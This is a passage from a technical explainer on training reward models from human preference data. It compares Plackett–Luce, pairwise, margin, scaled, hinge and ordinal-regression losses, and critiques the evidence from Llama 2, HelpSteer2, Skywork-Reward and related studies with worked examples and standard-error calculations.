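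Their synthetic experiment used five features, 100 possible answers and 200 rounds. With sets of five, M-AUPO ended 0.02 short of the best reward using split pairs and 0.04 short using the full likelihood. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximation in choosing sets, and the baselines support this explanation. When the program chose sets at random, the shortfalls were 0.07 with split pairs and 0.08 with the full likelihood. The shortfalls also differed by 0.01 in a baseline that used only pairs, for which the two losses are identical. On real questions and answers, they ran only the split version, with an existing reward model as the labeller, so those results show that longer rankings help but don't compare the losses.

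*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, though with robots instead of text. A simulated arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images by how near the task was to completion, and the researchers trained the reward model with each loss on rankings collected the same way. Each figure is the average success rate over five runs.

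| Task | Images ranked | Plackett–Luce | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Split pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the last row, where Plackett–Luce won with a p-value of 0.045. Correcting for nine comparisons raises that to 0.405, which is no evidence of a difference. Five runs are also too few to detect an advantage of the size that theory predicts, because the results vary so much between runs. With split pairs and five images, the success rates on the door task were 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0%.

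Language-model developers have also used the full likelihood. Zhu and Jiao were among the Berkeley researchers who built the Starling models. The 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, released in 2023, was trained with the Plackett–Luce loss on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. Lee and colleagues later used Nectar's prompts and answers in their experiments. Starling shows that the loss is practical for a real reward model, but showing that it works better than split pairs would require training a second model on the same rankings with split pairs.

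Other work skipped the reward model and trained the language model directly on rankings. LiPO, from 2024, treated this as a ranking problem like those search engines solve. Its recommended version still compared pairs, but gave more weight to those whose order most affects the quality of the list.

### Preferences that are nearly certain

When labellers almost always agree, small errors in a fitted probability can hide large errors in the scores. In an example adapted from Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, labellers prefer P to R 99% of the time and Q to R 98% of the time, and nobody compares P with Q. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds of P beating R by the odds of R beating Q, so P should beat Q with odds of $99/49$, or 67% of the time.

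Suppose two training runs both learn the 98% exactly but get the 99% slightly wrong, with 98.01% in the first run and 99.99% in the second. The first run then predicts that P beats Q 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) Yet the average loss on the P–R labels is close to its minimum of 0.056 in both runs, at 0.059 in the first and 0.092 in the second.

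They also prove that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry for three or more completions, and conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust. The theorem is a weak reason to choose the Plackett–Luce loss, because it compares different quantities. For Bradley–Terry, it measures how much the probability of one pair changes with the probability of another, while for Plackett–Luce it measures this for entire rankings. Once a Plackett–Luce model has its scores, it predicts P against Q with the same formula as Bradley–Terry, so an error in P's score changes that prediction by the same amount.

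Their experiments don't test the claim about longer rankings either. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairwise preferences among dogs, cats and birds, holding one preference at 99% and varying another. Fairly small changes in the training data moved the model's preference on the pair missing from that data from near 0 to near 1, though some of these swings fell outside the regions where the theory predicts them.

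A longer ranking does help in a simpler way, because a labeller who ranks P, Q and R together has to compare P with Q. Both losses use that comparison, which constrains the gap between P's and Q's scores more tightly than comparing each with R does. It is therefore better to put good completions in the same set than to compare each only with an obviously bad one.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) protects direct training on rankings against wrong labels by also considering the worst ranking the labeller might have given, which is the one with the highest Plackett–Luce loss. That ranking always lists the completions from lowest score to highest, so finding it doesn't require searching through all the orders. In the running example it is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 7.161.

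### The near-identical answers, fully ranked

In the earlier example of a split vote, 60% of people liked two near-identical completions, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and 40% liked $y_3$. The best-of-three loss put $y_3$ on top. Now let everyone rank all three, ordering $y_1$ and $y_2$ at random because they see no difference between them:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | 0.3 |
| $y_2, y_1, y_3$ | 0.3 |
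| $y_3, y_1, y_2$ | 0.2 |
| $y_3, y_2, y_1$ | 0.2 |

We set the strength $e^r$ of $y_1$ and $y_2$ to 1 and write $s$ for the strength of $y_3$. In the split pairs, $y_3$ beats $y_1$ 40% of the time and beats $y_2$ equally often, so the best fit is $s = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3$.

For Plackett–Luce, the average loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\log(2+s) + 0.6\log(1+s) - 0.4\log s$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

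$$\frac{1}{2+s} + \frac{0.6}{1+s} = \frac{0.4}{s}$$

The solution is $s = 1/2$, where both sides equal 0.8. Both losses rank the majority's completions first. Plackett–Luce does so only because of the second stage, where the majority, having picked one of the twins, always picks the other over $y_3$.

Split pairs also get the size of the lead right. They put $y_1$ ahead of $y_3$ by 0.405, which corresponds to the 60% who prefer it, while Plackett–Luce puts it ahead by 0.693, as if 67% did. This exaggeration can change the order when opinion is closer. If we replace 0.6 with $m$ and 0.4 with $1-m$, Plackett–Luce favours the twins whenever $m$ is above $4/9$, so it would put them first even if 45% of people liked them and 55% liked $y_3$. Plackett–Luce rewards a completion here for having a near-copy in the set, whereas the best-of-three loss penalises it.

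This calculation covers one example, with two clear camps and an exact copy, and doesn't prove that splitting is always safer. Procaccia's team showed that duplicates can also mislead a model trained on pairs. But pairs do have some theoretical support beyond Plackett–Luce. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) shows that splitting rankings into pairs can find the best item efficiently under many kinds of independent noise, including kinds that violate IIA. Recovering all the scores is harder, and Khetan and Oh cite a proof that no selection of pairs recovers them for every such model.

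### Rankings don't set an absolute scale

A loss on a whole ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each stage's fraction by $e^c$, which cancels, so the likelihood stays the same. In the running example, scores of 11, 12, 10 and 9 give the same three losses as 1, 2, 0 and −1. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026), which uses Plackett–Luce to combine several cheap reward models into one, also states that rankings determine the reward only up to an additive constant. Since each ranking concerns one prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as with pairs.

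Doubling all four scores doubles the gaps between them and raises the loss from 1.923 to 2.293, so rankings carry information about how far apart the scores should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Plackett–Luce as "capturing relative margins", which is true in this sense, but the pairwise loss captures them too. In both, the gaps come from how consistently labellers choose one completion over another, not from labellers' ratings of how much better it is.

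## Adding a margin for how much better an answer is

For Llama 2, Meta's researchers built the labeller's rating of preference strength into the loss. They subtracted a margin $m$ from the preferred completion's lead before applying the sigmoid:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The margin depends only on the grade the labeller chose. The researchers tried two scales:

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin |
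|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 |

The margin was meant to teach the reward model to score very different completions further apart. This assumes labellers use the grades in the same way.

### How a margin changes the update

In the running example, the labeller prefers A to C, and A leads by 1. The loss and the push on each score depend on the margin:

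| Margin | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A margin has the same effect on the loss as lowering the preferred answer's lead by that amount. With a margin of 3, a pair whose preferred answer leads by 1 has the same loss as a pair with no margin whose preferred answer trails by 2.

This changes which pairs have the most influence on training. The model in the example wrongly scores B above A. Suppose the labeller rates A negligibly better than B and significantly better than C. With the large margins, the misordered pair A–B gets a push of 0.731 and the correctly ordered pair A–C gets 0.881, so training pushes harder to widen a correct gap than to fix a mistake. With the small margins, A–C gets only 0.500, so the misordered pair gets the larger push.

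### Why this is no longer a Bradley–Terry likelihood

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of the two choices, $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$, add up to 1. With a margin $m$, the loss uses $\sigma(d-m)$ and $\sigma(-d-m)$ instead, which add up to less than 1. If two completions have equal scores, a margin of 1 gives each choice 0.269, for a total of 0.538, and a margin of 3 gives a total of 0.095.

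The missing probability can be interpreted as the probability of a tie. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended Bradley–Terry to allow ties, and in their model a win has exactly the probability $\sigma(d-m)$. Fitting that model requires data with ties, because tied pairs pull scores back together. Meta's labellers had to choose a winner, and the weakest grade had a margin of zero, so nothing in the data has that effect.

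As a result, the fitted lead no longer matches how divided people are. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefer $y_w$, the rest prefer $y_l$, and all of them give the same grade. The average loss is lowest where the pushes from the two groups cancel:

$$p\,\sigma(m-d) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m+d)$$

Writing $q = 1-p$, this is a quadratic equation in $e^d$, with the solution

$$e^d = \frac{(p-q)e^m + \sqrt{(p-q)^2e^{2m} + 4pq}}{2q}$$

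| Share who prefer $y_w$ | Best lead, no margin | Best lead, $m=1$ | Best lead, $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 0.370 | 1.552 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 1.431 | 3.291 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 3.098 | 5.080 |

When 70% prefer $y_w$, a margin of 1 raises the lead that minimizes the loss from 0.847 to 1.431. Passing that lead through the sigmoid gives an estimated preference rate of 81% instead of 70%. A margin of 3 raises the estimate to 96%.

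The margin also stretches the lead more when the majority is smaller. A margin of 3 multiplies the lead by 7.7 for a 55% majority and by 2.3 for a 90% majority, so pairs that divide people almost evenly get scores that imply a clear winner. Labellers will probably give the top grade mostly to pairs they agree on, which limits this distortion, but a labeller who uses that grade freely will make it worse.

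Larger leads also weaken the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. For a 70% majority, adding a margin of 1 has the same effect on the trained language model as multiplying the penalty's weight $\beta$ by 0.59. A developer who adds a margin should rescale the scores or tune $\beta$ again. Even after rescaling, the margin will have stretched some leads more than others.

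### What Meta measured

Meta's researchers compared both sets of margins with the plain pairwise loss on their helpfulness data. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each reward model ordered correctly.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
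| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains were largest on the clearest pairs, at 1.3 points with the small margin and 1.6 with the large one. On near-ties, the large margin did slightly worse than no margin and 0.7 points worse than the small one.

The average gain of half a point is close to what chance could produce. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most 14,000 pairs. The standard error of one accuracy is then at least

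$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{14{,}000}} = 0.0041$$

or 0.4 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models order a fraction $q$ of the $n$ pairs differently and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^2}{n}}$$

If the two models disagree on 5% of the pairs, the standard error is 0.19 points, and a gain of 0.5 points is convincing. At 10%, the standard error is 0.27 points, and the gain falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. At 20%, it is 0.38 points, and the gain could easily be chance. The gain meets the threshold only if the models disagree on about 9% of the pairs or fewer. Meta didn't publish the rate of disagreement, but 9% would be low for two models that are both close to guessing on near-ties.

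The gain on the clearest pairs looks more reliable, but it comes from a smaller sample. If a tenth of the test pairs had the top grade and the models disagreed on 10% of those, the standard error would be 0.8 points, compared with a gain of 1.6. The small and large margins give similar results, but both were measured against the same baseline model, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. These standard errors also don't include the variation from training the same model twice.

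The margin had a clearer effect on the scores, moving them towards two extremes and leaving fewer in the middle. The large margin did this more strongly. We would expect this if the margin widens small leads the most. Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change and suggested more work on calibration, which is how well the scores match real differences in quality.

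They also argued that accuracy on clearly different completions matters most for improving the language model. This is plausible early in training, when some completions are much worse than others. Later, the reward model mostly compares good completions with other good ones, and the large margin did worst on those pairs.

### Why Llama 3 dropped it

The share of near-ties in Meta's data rose from batch to batch. Each new batch contained replies from more recent versions of Llama 2-Chat, and as the model improved, labellers more often had to choose between two good replies. Near-ties have a margin of zero, so the margin affected a shrinking share of the data.

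In the ablation, the large margin's average gain depends on the mix of grades. It would be 0.7 points if the four grades were equally common, and 0.4 points if half the pairs were near-ties and the rest were split equally among the other three grades.

Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling", meaning that the margin helped less as the dataset grew, not that it did harm.

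Near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model, leaving the kind of pairs on which the margin had helped most. A more likely reason is that a large dataset already contains much of the information in the grades. Labellers choose a significantly better completion more consistently, so with enough similar pairs, a model trained with the plain loss learns to score it much higher anyway. A grade is more useful when the model has few other examples to learn from.

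### Weighting the loss instead

A developer can also use the grade to decide how much a pair counts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced this as the *scaled Bradley–Terry loss*:

$$L = -m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. A pair with weight 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the same batch.

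The two losses give extra weight to different pairs. The table shows the gradient on each score for a pair with the top grade.

| Lead | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 2.858 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |

The margin hardly changes the gradient on a badly misordered pair, because that gradient is already near 1 and a margin can't raise it above 1. It mainly keeps the gradient from shrinking on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The weight triples the gradient on every pair, so most of the increase falls on misordered pairs, where the gradient is largest.

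Wang and colleagues suggest that the high loss the margin gives to pairs the model already ranks correctly could lead it away from correct predictions. This can't happen on any single pair, because the margin always pushes the preferred completion further ahead. Any harm would have to come through the shared weights, if widening the gaps on easy pairs worsened the scores on harder ones.

Weighting each comparison by its grade doesn't change the best Bradley–Terry lead when everyone gives the same grade. If 70% prefer $y_w$, the best lead is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$ whatever the weight. But the lead changes if one side feels more strongly. Suppose the 70% all say "much better", with weight 3, and the 30% all say "slightly better", with weight 1. The majority then has $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ units of weight against 0.3, and the best lead rises to $\log 7 = 1.946$. This is an error if the reward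 is meant to measure how many people prefer an answer, but not if it is meant to measure how strongly they prefer it.

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses using the same data and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They started training from two versions of the model: the ordinary instruction-following model and a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

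| Loss | From the ordinary model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before this extra training, so only the scaled loss improved it. When training started from the ordinary model, adding the margin did not change the overall score, but it raised safety accuracy from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered reasoning accuracy from 97.9% to 94.8%.

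The advantage of the scaled loss is modest relative to the noise. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, before allowing for the benchmark's weighting of its categories. The team also searched over three learning rates and reported whichever of up to four saved versions of a model scored best on RewardBench. They did this for all three losses, but picking the best of several noisy results makes a small difference between the losses less reliable.

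When the team used the same three ideas to train a language model directly with DPO, the differences nearly vanished. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of almost 3 points either way. The team didn't try reinforcement learning with reward models trained with the plain or margin loss, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of loss would have changed the language model that reinforcement learning produced.

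The grades in this dataset were unusually clean. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar grades and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw grades to 0.878 after filtering. A developer with one label per pair will have noisier grades, and a weight of 3 triples the effect of a wrong label. Wang and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem because people make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better.

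NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its next dataset, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites the earlier result as the reason. This shows that the developers trusted the method, but it isn't a second test of it.

### Checking what the code does

All three losses are easy to implement:

```
lead   = score(prompt, better) - score(prompt, worse)
plain  = -log_sigmoid(lead)
margin = -log_sigmoid(lead - m[grade])
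scaled = -weight[grade] * log_sigmoid(lead)
```

A loss's name doesn't always match its formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss "with margin" that multiplies the pairwise loss by 1, 3 or 10, which makes it the scaled loss with steeper weights. A developer who went by the name and subtracted 10 from the lead would train the model toward odds of more than 22,000 to 1.

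Hugging Face's TRL library added support for Llama 2's loss in 2023. If the dataset had a column named "margin", the reward trainer subtracted its values from the lead. A developer who puts weights in that column gets the wrong loss without an error message, but can catch the mistake by checking the trainer's code and computing the loss for one pair by hand. With a lead of 1 and a grade of 3, the margin loss should be 2.127 and the scaled loss 0.940.

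Multiplying the loss on strongly preferred pairs is a safer way to implement the scaled loss than copying those pairs in the dataset. Copying requires no code changes, but if the trainer shuffles the copies into different batches, they can cause the same overfitting that OpenAI found with shuffled pairs.

### A fixed gap for every pair

A margin can also be the same for every pair, in which case it needs no ratings. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tested two losses of this kind, which they call hinge and margin mean squared error:

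$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m - d), \qquad L_{\text{squared}} = (d - m)^2$$

The hinge loss pushes the two scores apart with constant force until the lead reaches $m$, then stops. The squared loss also stops pushing them apart at $m$, but it pulls them back together if the lead exceeds $m$.

The hinge and squared losses treat disagreement among labellers differently. With $m = 1$, the best lead under the hinge loss is 1 for any majority below 100%, so the lead shows which completion most labellers prefer but not how large the majority is. Under the squared loss, the best lead is $m(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the share of labellers who prefer the completion, so majorities of 55%, 70% and 90% give leads of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. This lead is proportional to the winner's advantage in votes and never exceeds $m$.

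Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with eight losses on about 80,000 pairs and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
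| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Focal loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly with a clear score gap, and a variant adds a penalty for gaps near zero. The tempered log limits how much a badly misordered pair can add to the loss, which should help when some labels are wrong.

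The temperature version divides the lead by a constant before applying the sigmoid, so multiplying every score by that constant would give back the plain loss. The two losses can therefore represent the same preferences equally well, yet their chat accuracies differ by 1.5 points. Since training details can produce a difference that large, the half-point gap between the plain and hinge losses is weak evidence against the hinge.

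The cross-entropy result is too poor to attribute to noise. This loss trains the model to give each preferred completion a high score and each rejected one a low score, without comparing the two. The model therefore has to learn a common scale across prompts, but the labels don't contain that information.

About 5,000 training prompts in this experiment may have overlapped with RewardBench. This casts doubt on the absolute scores more than on the comparison between losses, because the team trained with the same data for every loss. After the team removed the overlapping prompts, models retrained with the plain loss scored slightly higher.

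### Learning the thresholds from the grades

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that margins and weights are numbers someone made up, with no account of how a labeller decides on a grade. They use *ordinal regression*, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The labeller's impression of the lead includes some noise, and the grade depends on which thresholds that impression passes. If $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for grade $k$, then

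$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(d - \zeta_k) - \sigma(d - \zeta_{k+1})$$

The top grade has no threshold above it, so its probability is $\sigma(d - \zeta_k)$. The negative log of this probability is Llama 2's loss with the threshold $\zeta_k$ as the margin, so the margin loss has a sound statistical interpretation for the top grade.

For the lower grades, the margin loss lacks the second term. Suppose the thresholds for slightly better, better and significantly better are 1, 2 and 3, as in Meta's large margins, and the model gives a lead of 4 to a pair that the labeller called slightly better. The margin loss is only 0.049, and it still pushes the scores further apart. Under ordinal regression, the loss is 2.634, and the gradient pulls the scores back together. The margin loss treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", so it never penalises a lead for being too large.

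*Soft labels* are a simpler way to limit the lead. They turn each grade into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest, and train the model to match it. For those two grades, the loss is lowest at leads of 2.944 and 0.619 and rises if the lead is larger or smaller. The developer still has to choose the probabilities.

Ordinal regression learns the thresholds along with the reward model. If the model fits every training label, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large thresholds, but the developer has to tune the strength of the penalty.

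They tested the losses on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on two datasets with graded pairs. Averaging their six results for each loss gives these accuracies on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another test set:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, same in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
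| Learned thresholds, separate for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |

The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six cases on RewardBench, but the margin loss won four of six on RM-Bench, so these results don't confirm NVIDIA's finding that the scaled loss is better. Thresholds that are the same in both directions had the best average on both test sets. Allowing them to differ lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, to below that of the margin loss, so better statistical foundations don't guarantee a better reward model.

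Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The models also trained for eight epochs, although Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry models overfitted after one. Afsharrad and colleagues kept the version with the best validation accuracy, which limits overfitting but may favor some losses over others.

The main benchmark comparison omits the plain pairwise loss, so it can't show whether using the grades helped. The plain loss appears only in a separate test with one of the models, where learned thresholds reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average gap on the wrongly ordered pairs also fell by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501, but this figure is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds keeps all the scores small. Dividing every score by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without correcting any pairs.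 A fair comparison would first put the two models' scores on the same scale.

In another test, the researchers fitted thresholds to the leads from finished reward models and used them to predict which of seven grades people had given to 448 held-out pairs. Uniform guessing would be right 14% of the time. The margin model was right 16.1% of the time and the scaled model 10.9%, while the model that had learned its thresholds during training reached 29.7%. So a developer may not be able to read a lead as "slightly better" or "much better", even when the reward model was trained with margins.

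## Estimating preference strength when ratings are missing or unreliable

Most preference datasets record which completion the labeller preferred but not by how much. A developer who wants to use preference strength has to estimate it from something else, such as the scores of other reward models or the time the labeller took. A margin based on such an estimate is called an *adaptive margin* because it can differ for every pair.

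### Score gaps from earlier reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different random order each time. They measured the strength of a preference as the preferred completion's average lead across the ten models:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\bigl(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

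They then trained a new reward model with $\hat\mu$ as the margin, so the loss on a pair with lead $d$ is $-\log\sigma(d-\hat\mu)$. The formula in the paper puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant to the loss and so not affect training.

The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The strength was 9.16 for one pair in which the labeller preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models on average scored the rejected completion higher even though they had trained on the label.

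To check these estimates, the team had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Negative strength is therefore a good sign of a doubtful label. A model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest strength did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels improved its performance.

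The check is weaker evidence about the size of the strengths. Agreement of 95.6% corresponds to a lead of 3.08, while a lead of 9.16 implies odds of about 9,500 to 1. GPT-4's mistakes explain some of that difference, but the ensemble is probably overconfident about its clearest pairs.

The team also trained on the strongest 10% of pairs alone. The training loss quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Adding the margin helped only a little. Soft labels helped more, and the two together worked best, though the paper shows these results only as curves. The soft labels gave the rejected completion a small share $\alpha$ of the label:

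$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

These soft labels, like the ones for grades, limit the lead, which a margin alone doesn't do. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\log 9 \approx 2.197$. Replacing $d$ with $d-\hat\mu$ in both terms of the soft-label loss moves this minimum to $\hat\mu + 2.197$, so each pair has its own finite target. This may be why combining soft labels with a margin worked.

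Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the adaptive margin almost always helps on the full dataset. Their other results suggest that correcting the labels mattered more. The reward model with only a margin overfitted to noisy labels much as the standard reward model did. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for drift, both reward models led the language model to move away from its starting point rapidly and erratically late in training. With reward models trained on flipped or softened labels, the drift was steady.

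The method's main weakness is that the ten models share their data and architecture, so they share most of their mistakes. Averaging removes only the noise from the order of training. Their estimates also varied most for the pairs at the two extremes, so the largest margins are among the least certain. The developer also has to train ten extra reward models to get the margins.

### Grades from a language model

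A language model can grade the pairs instead. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade part of HH-RLHF on a four-level scale like Llama 2's, from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure". They subtracted a grade-based margin from the chosen response's lead in reward, but they don't list the margin for each grade.

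| Test set | No margin | GPT-4 margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that GPT-4 graded | 64.26% | 65.56% |
| HH-RLHF test set | 60.77% | 61.68% |

These gains are about as small as Llama 2's. If the two models order 10% of the pairs differently, it takes about 2,300 test pairs to show a 1.3-point gain convincingly and about 4,600 to show a 0.9-point gain.

The method assumes that GPT-4 and the labellers apply the same standard for a strong preference. It also assumes that the labels are right, because none of the four grades lets GPT-4 mark the rejected completion as better. A mislabelled pair still pushes the scores in the wrong direction, even if it gets the lowest grade. Since GPT-4 disagreed with most of the weakest labels in the previous study, it would be better to ask it for the preferred completion first and the grade second, with each pair shown in both orders.

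Grading each completion separately takes fewer calls than grading each pair. The reward model INF-ORM based the weights of 1, 3 and 10 mentioned earlier on GPT-4o's grades of pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives them from labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" on each completion. A pair gets a weight of 1 if both completions have the same label, 3 if the labels are adjacent and 10 if one is good and the other bad. Nine completions then need nine labels instead of 36 pair grades, but two good completions always get a weight of 1, however much they differ.

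### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid a rating scale altogether. The labeller looks at two preferences, which may concern different prompts, and says which is stronger. The loss then uses the weaker preference's current lead, $d_w$, as the margin for the stronger one's lead, $d_s$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(d_s - \text{sg}[d_w]\bigr)$$

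The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, makes the training program use the value of $d_w$ but treat it as a constant when it computes the update.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer to a cooking question a lead of 0.5 and the preferred answer to a legal question a lead of 1.2. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 for each possible judgement, treating the four scores as independent parameters. Each lead changes by twice the push, because one score rises and the other falls by the same amount.

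| | Legal preference is stronger | Cooking preference is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.403 | 1.103 |
| Push on each score of the stronger pair | 0.332 | 0.668 |
| New leads with the gradient stopped | Legal 1.864, cooking 0.5 | Legal 1.2, cooking 1.836 |
| New leads without stopping it | Legal 1.864, cooking −0.164 | Legal −0.136, cooking 1.836 |

Without the stop-gradient, a single step reverses the weaker preference in both cases. The loss depends only on the difference between the two leads, so the optimiser can reduce it by lowering the weaker lead as easily as by raising the stronger one. Leads of −5 and −6 would give a loss of 0.313, lower than either loss in the table, even though the model would then score the rejected response higher in both pairs. Stopping the gradient leaves the loss the same but removes the gradient that lowers the weaker lead.

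This creates another problem, because the loss can now only raise leads. When a pair's lead rises, so does the margin in any comparison where that pair is the weaker one. Chittepu and colleagues found that training could become unstable, so they limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The lower limit also helps when the model ranks the weaker pair's responses in the wrong order. The margin would otherwise be negative and make the stronger pair's loss too small, whereas a margin of zero gives the plain pairwise loss.

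A preference gets a push only from comparisons in which it is the stronger one, so the choice of comparisons affects how much weight each preference gets. The team tried two methods, both with twice as many comparisons as preferences. In *random sampling*, each preference appears in four comparisons on average. A preference of median strength is the stronger one in about two of them, while a preference at the fifth percentile is stronger in an average of only 0.2. Random sampling therefore gives strong preferences more weight, as the scaled loss does. *Iterative sampling* pairs every preference with two weaker ones, so that each gets the same number of pushes.

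The experiments trained a language model directly with DPO, so they don't test the method on a separate reward model. The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored each completion. The researchers used the score differences to decide which preference was stronger, then discarded the scores. Two of the baselines used the score differences directly, as margins or as weights. The researchers used UltraRM, a larger reward model, to measure win rates against plain DPO.

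| Method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
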